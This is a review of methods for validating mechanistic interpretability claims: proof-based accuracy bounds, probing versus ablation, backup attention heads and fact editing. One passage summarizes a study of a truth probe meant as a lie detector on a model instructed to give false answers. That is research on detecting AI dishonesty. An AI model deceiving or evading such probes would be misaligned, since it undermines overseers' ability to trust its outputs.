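Wu, Jaburi and colleagues compared the explanations by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For every pair of inputs, it computes how far the right answer's logit leads in the idealized network, and the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is 5 and the difference is at most 2, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 6, the program doesn't count the pair as correct, even if the real network gets it right.

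The researchers trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Running every pair of elements through a network took 2.20 seconds on average and showed an accuracy of 100 per cent. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4 per cent on average. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

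In many of the networks where the new account failed, the researchers found that it failed because either the neurons did not share the direction $a$ or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported. Someone who checked only for those properties would have concluded that all the networks worked in the same way.

Causal tests had not revealed the gap. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction as before. The interventions therefore add little support for the coset account, since they give similar results when it is false.

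The zeros for the coset account also need caution. Supporters of a rival account wrote that program, and they admit that it may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the cosets don't explain. A zero shows that this program could not derive the network's accuracy from the cosets, but perhaps a better one could. The guarantees near 100 per cent are much stronger evidence, because a program of this kind can't overstate a network's accuracy, even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

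### How many explanations can pass the usual tests

Further work resolved both disputes, which might suggest that each network has one correct explanation and that enough testing will find it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined this assumption in networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

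One can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. The researchers tested two:

| Inputs A, B | "A or B", "not both" | "B but not A", "A but not B" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The algorithm in the second column outputs 1 if both of its intermediate values are 1, and the algorithm in the third column outputs 1 if either of its own is 1. The two algorithms give the same answer on every input but use different steps to compute it.

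The researchers counted the explanations that passed under each of two common approaches. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits computed the function perfectly, and the search found 25 interpretations whose logical operations matched the neurons' activations exactly. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, as in distributed alignment search. With this approach, the search found 159 ways to match one of the two algorithms to groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, and both algorithms had such matches.

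These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The paper defines a circuit as a set of neurons and connections, so two circuits that differ by one connection count as different even if the connection hardly matters. A six-neuron network is also an extreme case, and the results don't show how many explanations would survive in a language model. But the two algorithms are different, and both passed the strictest version of a test that researchers use on much larger models, so the choice between them is underdetermined. Unlike the earlier result about unrestricted alignment maps, this one doesn't depend on an elaborate function, because the matches used plain groups of neurons.

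The paper discusses several responses: accepting any explanation that allows good predictions or control of the network, adopting stricter criteria, or requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria at once. The last is closest to combining weights, ablations and probes, and the Clock and the Pizza are an example of how it can work. Both explained the circular embeddings and the perfect accuracy, but only one also explained the dependence on $a-b$.

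### Proofs and axioms as stricter tests

The programs for $S_5$ follow a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Better understanding should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

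Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had a single attention head and no MLP layer. The QK circuit directs more attention to larger numbers, multiplying the attention by about 3.4 for each step up, and the OV circuit copies the number it attends to. With 64 possible numbers in each of four places, there are about 16.8 million inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the result with the proofs:

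| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the network | $2^{47}$ | 99.9 |
| Cubic | The split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path | $2^{25}$ | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic | Also how each of these parts works | $2^{21}$ | 70.2 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It still checks each part of the network by trying all possibilities. The sub-cubic proof replaces some of this checking with claims about how the parts work, and every inaccuracy in those claims lowers the guarantee.

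One can think of such a proof as an ablation that replaces the unexplained part of the network with the most damaging values possible, rather than with zeros or an average. Li and Janson's optimal ablation instead uses the least harmful constant. If an explanation holds in the worst case, its success cannot be due to a favorable choice of replacement values.

The same strictness limits the method. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.8 and there are ten unexplained terms, each adding or subtracting 0.1. If their signs are random, their total is typically about 0.3 in size, and the network is nearly always right. In the worst case the total is 1, which is larger than the lead, so the proof fails. Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless errors, and found that they grow quickly when they pass through several parts of a network. A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for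 an explanation, but a low one may mean only that the noise is hard to bound.

Proofs of this kind do not yet extend to whole language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to imitate a layer using features that are easier to interpret. For models such as GPT-2, they proved limits, one layer at a time, on how far the replacement can differ from the original layer when words in the input are swapped for synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap was larger in later layers. They could not follow the inputs through the full model because existing verification programs do not scale that far. A small proven gap would support using the replacement in place of the layer, but would not show that researchers had labelled its features correctly.

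Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out axioms that an interpretation should satisfy to a good approximation over the inputs of interest, which is less than a worst-case guarantee. Under the equivalence axioms, the interpretation's value for an intermediate step should match the value read from the network's activations. Under the replaceability axioms, putting the interpretation's value back into the network should leave the output unchanged. The axioms apply both to single steps and to the whole chain of steps from the input onwards, because small errors add up. If each of three steps is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, the chain could be wrong on as many as 6 per cent.

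Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to the modular addition network and to a transformer trained on a problem in logic. Checking both equivalence and replaceability tests much the same things as combining probes with patching, but the researcher must state every step in advance. The result then depends on how finely the interpretation divides the computation. An interpretation with only two steps, "find the sum" and "output the sum", could pass in both a Clock network and a Pizza network, because it leaves out the step on which they differ.

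## When probes and ablations disagree

In the small arithmetic networks, the quantities that researchers could read from the activations were also the ones the networks used. Elsewhere, the two often differ. A probe may recover a variable whose removal doesn't change the output, or a component may strongly affect the output although a probe recovers little from it. Either mismatch can reveal something about the component, but it can also occur because the ablation left the variable in place or because researchers trained the probe on the wrong variable.

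### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property such as a word's part of speech, erasing that property from its activations should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test and applied it to the activations that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer. They erased each property by iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

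1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete what the probe reads. If it reads a single direction $w$ of length one, the activation $h$ becomes $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and delete what it reads as well.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label, to within one percentage point.

Deleting hundreds of directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also deleted equal numbers of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT could see the words in its input and predicted 94 per cent of them correctly.

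| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
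| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59 per cent of the time, but erasing the boundary information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09, though six points are too few to establish much.

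"Unused" here applies to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to guess hidden words instead of visible ones, erasing the boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random deletion did.

The grammatical relations show the opposite danger, because erasing them removed other information too. The erasure deleted 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. When the researchers gave the correct relation back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 74 per cent.

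Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of these experiments. In two of them, random deletion did more damage than INLP, so those two experiments give no evidence that BERT used the property. They then tried two methods that delete only one direction per label. Mean projection deletes the direction between the average activation for a label and the average for all other labels. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the labels.

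After either mean projection or LEACE, a new probe for grammatical relations was right 14 per cent of the time, close to the 11 per cent it would get by guessing. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79 per cent with mean projection and 87 per cent with LEACE, while random deletion left it at about 94. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but losing them lowers its accuracy by only 7 to 15 points. Most of the 87 points lost in the original experiment must have come from damage to other information.

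### Information that a probe reads but the model does not seem to use

For a string of nested brackets such as "([{}])", researchers can compute exactly what information a model needs. To close a bracket correctly, it needs only the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. It does not need the depth, which is the number of open brackets (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string), or the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

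In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on bracket sequences. A probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values for depth but only 0.35 for distance, so distance was only weakly decodable. Deleting the directions for depth, or a few of those for distance, had almost no effect. Stopping the second layer's head from attending to the top of the stack lowered accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

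This result is less clean than it looks because it compares two interventions as well as two kinds of variable. Sharma and colleagues also deleted the direction from which a probe reads the top of the stack. The model plainly needs this variable, yet deleting the direction did far less damage than blocking attention. Deleting a direction is therefore a weak test of whether these models use a variable. The researchers had fitted their probes to the output of the last layer, after the head has found its bracket. If they also deleted the directions there, the test could not show whether attention had used them earlier.

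Another of their experiments suggests that it had. Deleting the probe's directions from the head's queries and keys reduced its attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, from almost 1. Some of this may be general damage, since deleting eight random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 48 points. Sharma and colleagues think the attention layer probably uses this information. The null result from the residual stream is poor evidence that depth is irrelevant to closing brackets, though it may well be irrelevant.

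A similar question arises for probes that people want to use as lie detectors. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions incorrectly with "True" or "False", and studied a truth probe on the model. The probe reads a single direction in layer 20 and separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in the feature. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common (11 per cent), compared with two or three expected by chance. The overlap was about 12 per cent for shorter lists.

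They then ablated three equal-sized sets of features: features that appeared on both lists, features that ranked high only for the probe, and random features. Ablating the shared features flipped 13 per cent of the answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. Among 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the ablations had not made the model honest either.

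The contrast between 27 and 6 per cent is the most favourable one. Over five resamplings of the data, the shared features flipped 10.5 per cent and the probe-only features 5.9 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2 and 8.5 per cent. The shared features flipped more each time, but the gap was modest.

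The title also overstates the results. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18 per cent of the answers, so the model depends on what the probe reads. The researchers also chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, allowing for how active each feature was. Deleting these flipped 17.6 per cent, almost three times as many as deleting the 16 features best aligned with the probe, although the selection used no information about the model's answers. Picking out the important features failed only when the researchers used the probe's weights alone.

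*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in Llama-3.2-1B. Ablating features that fed only a probe changed none of the model's top predictions, while ablating features that fed only the model's output changed all of them. This difference is partly due to how the features were selected, since both groups exclude any feature that feeds both the probe and the output. The output-only groups were also about twice as large on average.

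### Heads that represent a pattern and heads that complete it

The mismatch can also concern whole attention heads. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, gave 17 language models sequences with an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, in which the next item is B. They had brain recordings from people who had done a version of the same task, and ranked each model's heads by three scores:

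- The brain score compares geometry. For each pair of the eight patterns, it asks whether the head's outputs differ more when the brain signals differ more.
- The concept score is high if a head's outputs are similar for the same pattern in English words, German words or symbols.
- The patching score measures how much the head's normal output raises the probability of the correct answer when copied into a run with scrambled patterns. The heads at the top are function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. For most models, the researchers estimated this score by attribution patching.

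The brain and patching rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03 in Llama-3.1-70B and 0.02 on average across the models. The correlation between the brain and concept rankings ranged from −0.20 to 0.33, so brain-like heads did not reliably represent the abstract pattern.

The researchers then set increasing numbers of heads to zero, in the order of each ranking. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 of 5,120 heads by patching score lowered accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Averaged over all 17 models, removing heads by patching score lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. The difference was up to 21 points for the concept ranking and up to 13 for the brain ranking. The geometry of a head's output is therefore some evidence of its importance, but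 much weaker evidence than patching provides.

Pinier and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about "novelty" heads, which attend to the one symbol that occurs only once. People look at that symbol too, yet removing these heads did less harm on average than removing random ones. The random heads came from all layers, however, and a head's layer may affect how much damage its removal does. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers compared removing 130 novelty heads with removing 130 "repetition" heads, which attend to repeated symbols, from roughly the same layers. Accuracy fell by 15 points without the novelty heads and by 5.5 without the repetition heads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that novelty heads contribute little.

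### Influence where a probe reads little

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions in one network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes. The model divides the image into patches and processes each one as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier reads the count from it.

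Suppose one image shows shapes A and B and another shows only A. The researchers copied the activation for A from the first image into the same position in the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, and copying in the other direction changed it from two to one. Since A is in both images, its activation must have carried something about the rest of the image. But linear probes recovered the total count poorly from these patches.

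In the final layers, the probes decoded the count from the object patches with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching their activations no longer changed the answer. Probes could also decode the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, although patching that token changed the answer only near the end.

Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the objects into CLS. Patching the CLS token there would then have little effect, because later layers overwrite it, while patching an object would still affect what those layers write. By the final layers, the transfer is over. This must be true at the very end, since no later attention layer can read the object patches.

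The probe may have done poorly in the middle layers simply because it had to choose among ten counts, whereas the patching test mostly measured whether the answer would move from one count to a neighbouring one. A patch that carried only the information that another shape was present could change the answer without letting the probe identify the count. The tests with more shapes fit this explanation. When an image had lost two of its three shapes, patching the remaining one raised the answer from one to two but never to three. A probe trained only to distinguish one shape from two would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers checked 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

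This direction of mismatch also contradicts an assumption behind amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. But in the invented example, where a later layer multiplies the component's two outputs, the model uses the information even though a linear probe for the answer fails. Barez and colleagues list among the method's assumptions that the target property can be decoded and that some procedure can erase only that property.

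### Refitting the probe after the ablation

Suppose a component stores a variable $s$, which is +1 or −1, twice, so its activation is $(s, s)$. A probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives $(0, s)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $s$ from the second coordinate without error.

The effect on the model depends on which copy the later layers read. If they read the second, the answers stay the same and $s$ looks unused, although the model may depend on it completely. If they read the first, the model fails even though $s$ is still available. In both cases the researcher has tested only one copy of the variable. INLP would go on to delete the second coordinate, leaving $(0, 0)$, and the model would then fail whichever copy it had been reading.

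Mean projection needs only one step here. The average activation is $(1, 1)$ when $s$ is +1 and $(-1, -1)$ when it is −1, so the difference lies along the diagonal. Deleting that direction removes both copies. This helps explain how Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could erase a property with a few dozen directions, whereas INLP used hundreds.

*Refit the Probe* demonstrates the problem with single directions in practice. The study trained transformers and four other kinds of network, each with four layers of 128 dimensions, to track one of three things: whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far (its parity), the combined result of successive shuffles of three objects, or the depth of nested brackets. After one probe direction was deleted, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

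On parity and shuffles, deleting that one direction cost the networks between 0 and 4.9 per cent of their accuracy above chance. A researcher would normally conclude that they hardly used the variable. With INLP, the loss was between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while equally many random directions cost at most 4 per cent. (An appendix gives losses of 19 and 32 per cent from single directions in two of the parity networks, so the contrast may be less sharp than this.)

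For bracket depth, a single deletion was misleading in the opposite way. The transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy, although a new probe could still read depth as well as before. The network was sensitive to the deleted direction, but because depth was still readable, the experiment did not test how the network would perform without it. These networks had learned to output depth, unlike those of Sharma and colleagues, so the results don't conflict if one set of networks used depth and the other did not.

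INLP did not always remove all the information a probe could use, either. The study stopped after deleting 100 directions, and in seven of the ten combinations some or all runs reached that limit before a new probe fell to chance. In one kind of recurrent network, a new probe still read the parity correctly 86 per cent of the time after the deletion, though the network had lost 96 per cent of its accuracy above chance. By the study's own reasoning, a loss like that does not show that the network needed the parity. The cleanest case is Mamba-2, an architecture that does not use attention. Deleting 66 directions on average brought a new probe for parity down to 52 per cent, where chance is 50. The network lost 97 per cent of its accuracy above chance, while random deletions caused no loss.

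Larger models spread the information more widely. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, deleting up to 256 directions brought probes to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On parity, these deletions still reduced the two models' accuracy above chance by 89 and 71 per cent, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for random directions. Deleting a single probe direction in the 130-million-parameter model had reduced it by just 0.02 per cent. That deletion removed almost nothing because the activations varied no more along the probe direction than along a random one.

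Comparing single-direction ablations across layers can mislead in a related way. When the same model tracked bracket depth, a probe was most accurate, at 99 per cent, in the last of the model's 24 layers. Deleting the probe's direction in that layer reduced performance by less than 1 per cent, but doing so four layers earlier reduced it by 46 per cent. Ablating the direction only in the layer with the best probe would have missed most of the effect.

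### Which dissociations are real

A null result from an ablation is good evidence that a variable is unused only if a new probe can no longer find the variable. By that standard, few of the cases are settled:

| Variable | Could a new probe read it after the intervention? | Effect on the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, visible words | No | None | Real dissociation at that layer |
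| Parity, one run of a Mamba network | No | None | Apparently real |
| Parity and shuffles, one direction deleted | Yes | Small | Failed ablation |
| Bracket depth and distance in the residual stream | Unknown | Almost none | Unresolved |
| Truth in Gemma, whole probe direction deleted | Unknown | 18 per cent of answers flipped | The model uses the direction |

Elazar and colleagues, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, and *Refit the Probe* all trained new probes after the erasure. So did *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), which tracked the accuracy of successive probes until it fell to chance in a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. Sharma and colleagues don't report doing this. Tiwari and colleagues measured how much the original probe's score changed, which would not reveal a second copy of the erased information.

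The Mamba run is the only one in *Refit the Probe* in which INLP reduced a newly trained probe to chance without any loss to the network. This result needs a caveat because the deletion took place after the last layer, where normally only a normalisation and a linear readout remain. A linear readout should not be able to recover what a linear probe can't, so either some information got through the normalisation or something went wrong in the measurement.

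Refitting matters less for Huang and Chang's experiments. They replaced a token's entire activation, which left no second copy of the count in that token, but other tokens could still hold copies. In the final layers, background patches also carried the count, so replacing one object patch may have had no effect because later layers could get the count from other tokens. The dissociation is certain only after the last attention layer. To establish it earlier, one would have to simultaneously patch every token that carries the count.

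After Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 repetition heads, a classifier trained on the intact model still identified the pattern from later heads' outputs every time. The pattern was therefore still present in the model, so the small loss of accuracy from removing the heads can't show how much the model needs the pattern.

If a new linear probe trained after the erasure performs at chance, this rules out only linear copies of the variable. *Refit the Probe* cites earlier work in which researchers blocked one kind of nonlinear probe and found that another kind could still recover the variable. Training a nonlinear probe after the erasure is therefore a sensible further check, though if it succeeds, it may have computed the variable itself rather than read a remaining copy.

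## When weights disagree with ablations or with representations

A head's weights or output can suggest that it is well suited to a task, yet removing it may change almost nothing. The model may never use the head for that task, or other heads may be able to perform the same function. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit show that these cases are hard to tell apart by removing one head at a time.

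### Heads that matter only when others are gone

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking that they had not missed any name movers. They removed the three they knew of and, to their surprise, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one stayed almost as large. They then repeated their path-patching search on the model without those three heads and found others that now had a large direct effect on the logits but had raised the logit difference only slightly before the removal. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2 per cent and no other role in the circuit, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

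In the intact model, four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave like name movers: they attend to names in the same way, and the more they attend to a name, the further their output lies along that name's direction. Wang and colleagues published copying scores for the name movers but not for these heads. Still, their outputs show that their OV matrices can copy names, at least in these sentences. The other four are less like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 and 9.7 attend mainly to the subject, which is the wrong answer.

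Removing the backup heads after the name movers shows what they contribute. In runs that kept only the circuit, the logit difference was 2.11 without the three name movers. Then removing heads 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7, one after another, lowered it to 0.81. The largest single drop, from 1.37 to 0.95, came from removing 11.2. This is unexpected because 11.2 normally writes the subject's name, and it suggests that the head behaves differently once the others are gone.

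In the same runs, removing head 9.6, one of the main name movers, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 when 9.9 and 10.0 had already been removed. Path patching shows that 9.6 is one of the three heads that contribute most to the right answer, but someone who had only these two figures would think it worked against that answer.

One can state the difference between an unused head and a redundant one precisely. Let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference after removing a set of heads $S$. The effect of removing head $h$ as well is

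$$\Delta(h \mid S) = F(S) - F(S \cup \{h\})$$

For an unused head, this effect is near zero whatever else is missing. For a redundant head, it is near zero when $S$ is empty but large for some other $S$. Take an invented model in which head A copies the name, B takes over when A is gone, and C could copy names but never attends to one:

| Heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
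| B | 3.5 |
| C | 3.5 |
| A | 3.3 |
| A and B | 1.5 |
| A and C | 3.3 |

Removing B or C alone gives the same null result, and only the last two rows show that B is redundant and C is unused. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and researchers found the backup name movers only after removing a triple. Weights can help narrow down which combinations to try. If a head's OV matrix copies names, it is worth ablating that head again with the known name movers removed.

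A head may also be redundant on one kind of text but not on another. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most name mover heads and their backups write towards the correct next token even when no heads are ablated, so the backup heads probably have a regular function outside the text where they appear redundant.

Redundancy can hide a component from ablation even if no other component changes its behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealized model whose components' outputs add up. Suppose the model answers "yes" when a score is positive, and two heads each add 3 to the score on sentence A and −1 on sentence B. The totals are 6 and −2. Patching either head's output from A into B changes B's score to 3 − 1 = 2, which flips the answer. Ablating either head leaves scores of 3 and −1, so both answers stay the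 same. Each head therefore looks dispensable under ablation, even though patching it is enough to change the answer. Ablating both heads leaves a score of 0 on both sentences, so the model can no longer distinguish them.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Whole layers can have unused capacity too. In the early 2020s, researchers hoped that if they found where a model stores a fact, they would know which weights to edit to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

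They located facts with causal tracing, a restoration test of the kind that Li and Janson later examined. They added random noise to the subject in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", then measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at one token. They edited facts with ROME, which adds a rank-one term to one MLP layer's weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing effects averaged over many facts had pointed to the early-to-middle layers.

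For individual facts, the tracing result barely helped predict whether an edit at a given layer would succeed. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to other layers still changed them. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

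There was little variation for tracing to predict, so these figures are weaker evidence against it than they seem. The average edit achieved over 96 per cent of the possible change in probability at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. But the conclusion also held for harder tasks and other editing methods, such as erasing a fact or fine-tuning a few layers. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers fed the edited model the same noisy prompts that tracing uses.

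Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit of "Spain" after "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". If an edit at layer 6 adds 12 to the logit of "Sweden", the model will answer "Sweden" even though the later layers still promote "Spain". The successful edit shows that layer 6 can supply a location, but it is little evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

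The tracing results are also open to question, since Li and Janson later found that using noise changed which attention layers such a test identified. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got much the same result when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

### Selecting heads by their weights

If weights show what a head can do, we should be able to identify a circuit's heads from their weights. Mechanistic Validity's *B09 — Weight Classifier* describes one way to try. It summarizes each head's QK and OV matrices in a few numbers, such as the size of the OV matrix and roughly how many directions each matrix uses, then trains a classifier on known circuits to predict from these numbers whether a head is a member.

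Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* compares this selection of heads with one made by edge attribution patching, a form of attribution patching that scores the connections between components. The project tested the two on IOI and on subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and reports a Jaccard similarity of about zero. Jaccard similarity is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* repeats the figure.

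This claim appears on a project website, and there is little to check it against. Neither page cites a paper or a dataset, and the lists of heads are sample entries in a reporting template. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* contradicts the claim, since it says that nobody has reported a systematic comparison for the IOI circuit and estimates the similarity at about 0.61. The project's few published weight measurements for this task, in Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C2 — Structural Plausibility*, concern heads 8.6 and 3.0. Both heads belong to the 2022 circuit, so the measurements give no sign of a conflict.

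Even if the figure is correct, weights and causal tests may not disagree. The classifier learns from circuits that researchers found through ablation and patching. The project's protocol sets a minimum F1 score of 0.70, which combines the share of selected heads that belong to the known circuit with the share of the circuit that the classifier finds. A list that scores 0.70 has a Jaccard similarity of 0.54 with the known circuit. If such a list had no overlap with the heads chosen by edge attribution patching, the conflict would be between two causal selections, the known circuit and the edge attribution patching heads. If those two selections agree, the classifier must have failed.

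A similarity of zero would also be suspiciously low for long lists. The protocol keeps the top fifth of heads by attribution score, which is 29 of the 144 in GPT-2 Small. Two random lists of that length would have a similarity of about 0.11, and an error such as mismatched head numbers could explain a lower value. The comparison is worth running, but the claim doesn't yet give a reason to doubt any label in the IOI circuit.

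### An overlap produced by tied scores

Sheng and Fu (2026) give enough detail in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* to trace a similar discrepancy to its source. They trained transformers with eight layers of 128 heads each to predict the next step in short formal proofs, then compared two of them, one trained normally and one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero.

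For each network, they searched for a small circuit that still gave the right answer when they ablated everything else. They counted how many of the circuit's connections ran through each head and listed the ten heads with the highest counts. On proofs that both networks got right, the two lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.666, which is about the same as sharing eight of ten heads.

They also scored individual weights by following gradients along a path between two inputs, then added up the scores for each head. The similarity of the top-ten lists was now 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random lists. Still, ablating the highest-ranked weights raised the loss more than ablating matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases, so the scores carried some information.

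Most of the difference between 0.666 and 0.00585 comes from ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by choosing the heads that came first in its numbering. If 1,000 heads all had the same score in both networks, taking the first ten from each would give identical lists and a similarity of 1, even though the scores don't show which heads matter. Two random choices of ten would share 0.1 heads on average. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the similarity fell from 0.666 to 0.028, without any change to the circuits or the scores. The weight-based scores had no ties at the cut-off.

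Networks trained from different random seeds also show the problem. Renumbering the heads in a layer doesn't change what a network computes, so there is no reason to expect head 5 in one network to match head 5 in another. Yet when ties were broken by head number, such networks had similarities of up to 0.953.

Both scores therefore largely support the conclusion that these networks do not share their top heads, though the networks could still share a mechanism. In one proof that Sheng and Fu examined in detail, information followed roughly the same path in both networks, from early reading components through a selector to a late attention layer, but the components at each stage differed. Their comparison also does not strictly set weights against ablations, because gradient scores depend on the inputs. These scores estimate the causal effects of weights for those inputs rather than showing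 what the weights could do.

### The same function with different representations

Renumbering heads is one of many changes to a network's weights that cancel out before the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied such changes in networks simple enough to analyse completely. The networks multiply the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activation, then multiply that by $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

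$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x$$

so one can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ without changing any output.

For example, let $W_1$ and $W_2$ both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that the network returns its input, and let

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Original network | Changed network |
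|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Hidden activation for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of the two activations | 0 | 0.95 |
| Output for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output for input (1, 0) with the first hidden unit at zero | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) |

The two networks compute the same function, but their internal representations of the two inputs look unrelated in one network and nearly identical in the other. Ablating the first hidden unit also has different effects in each network, so a label for that unit in one would be wrong in the other.

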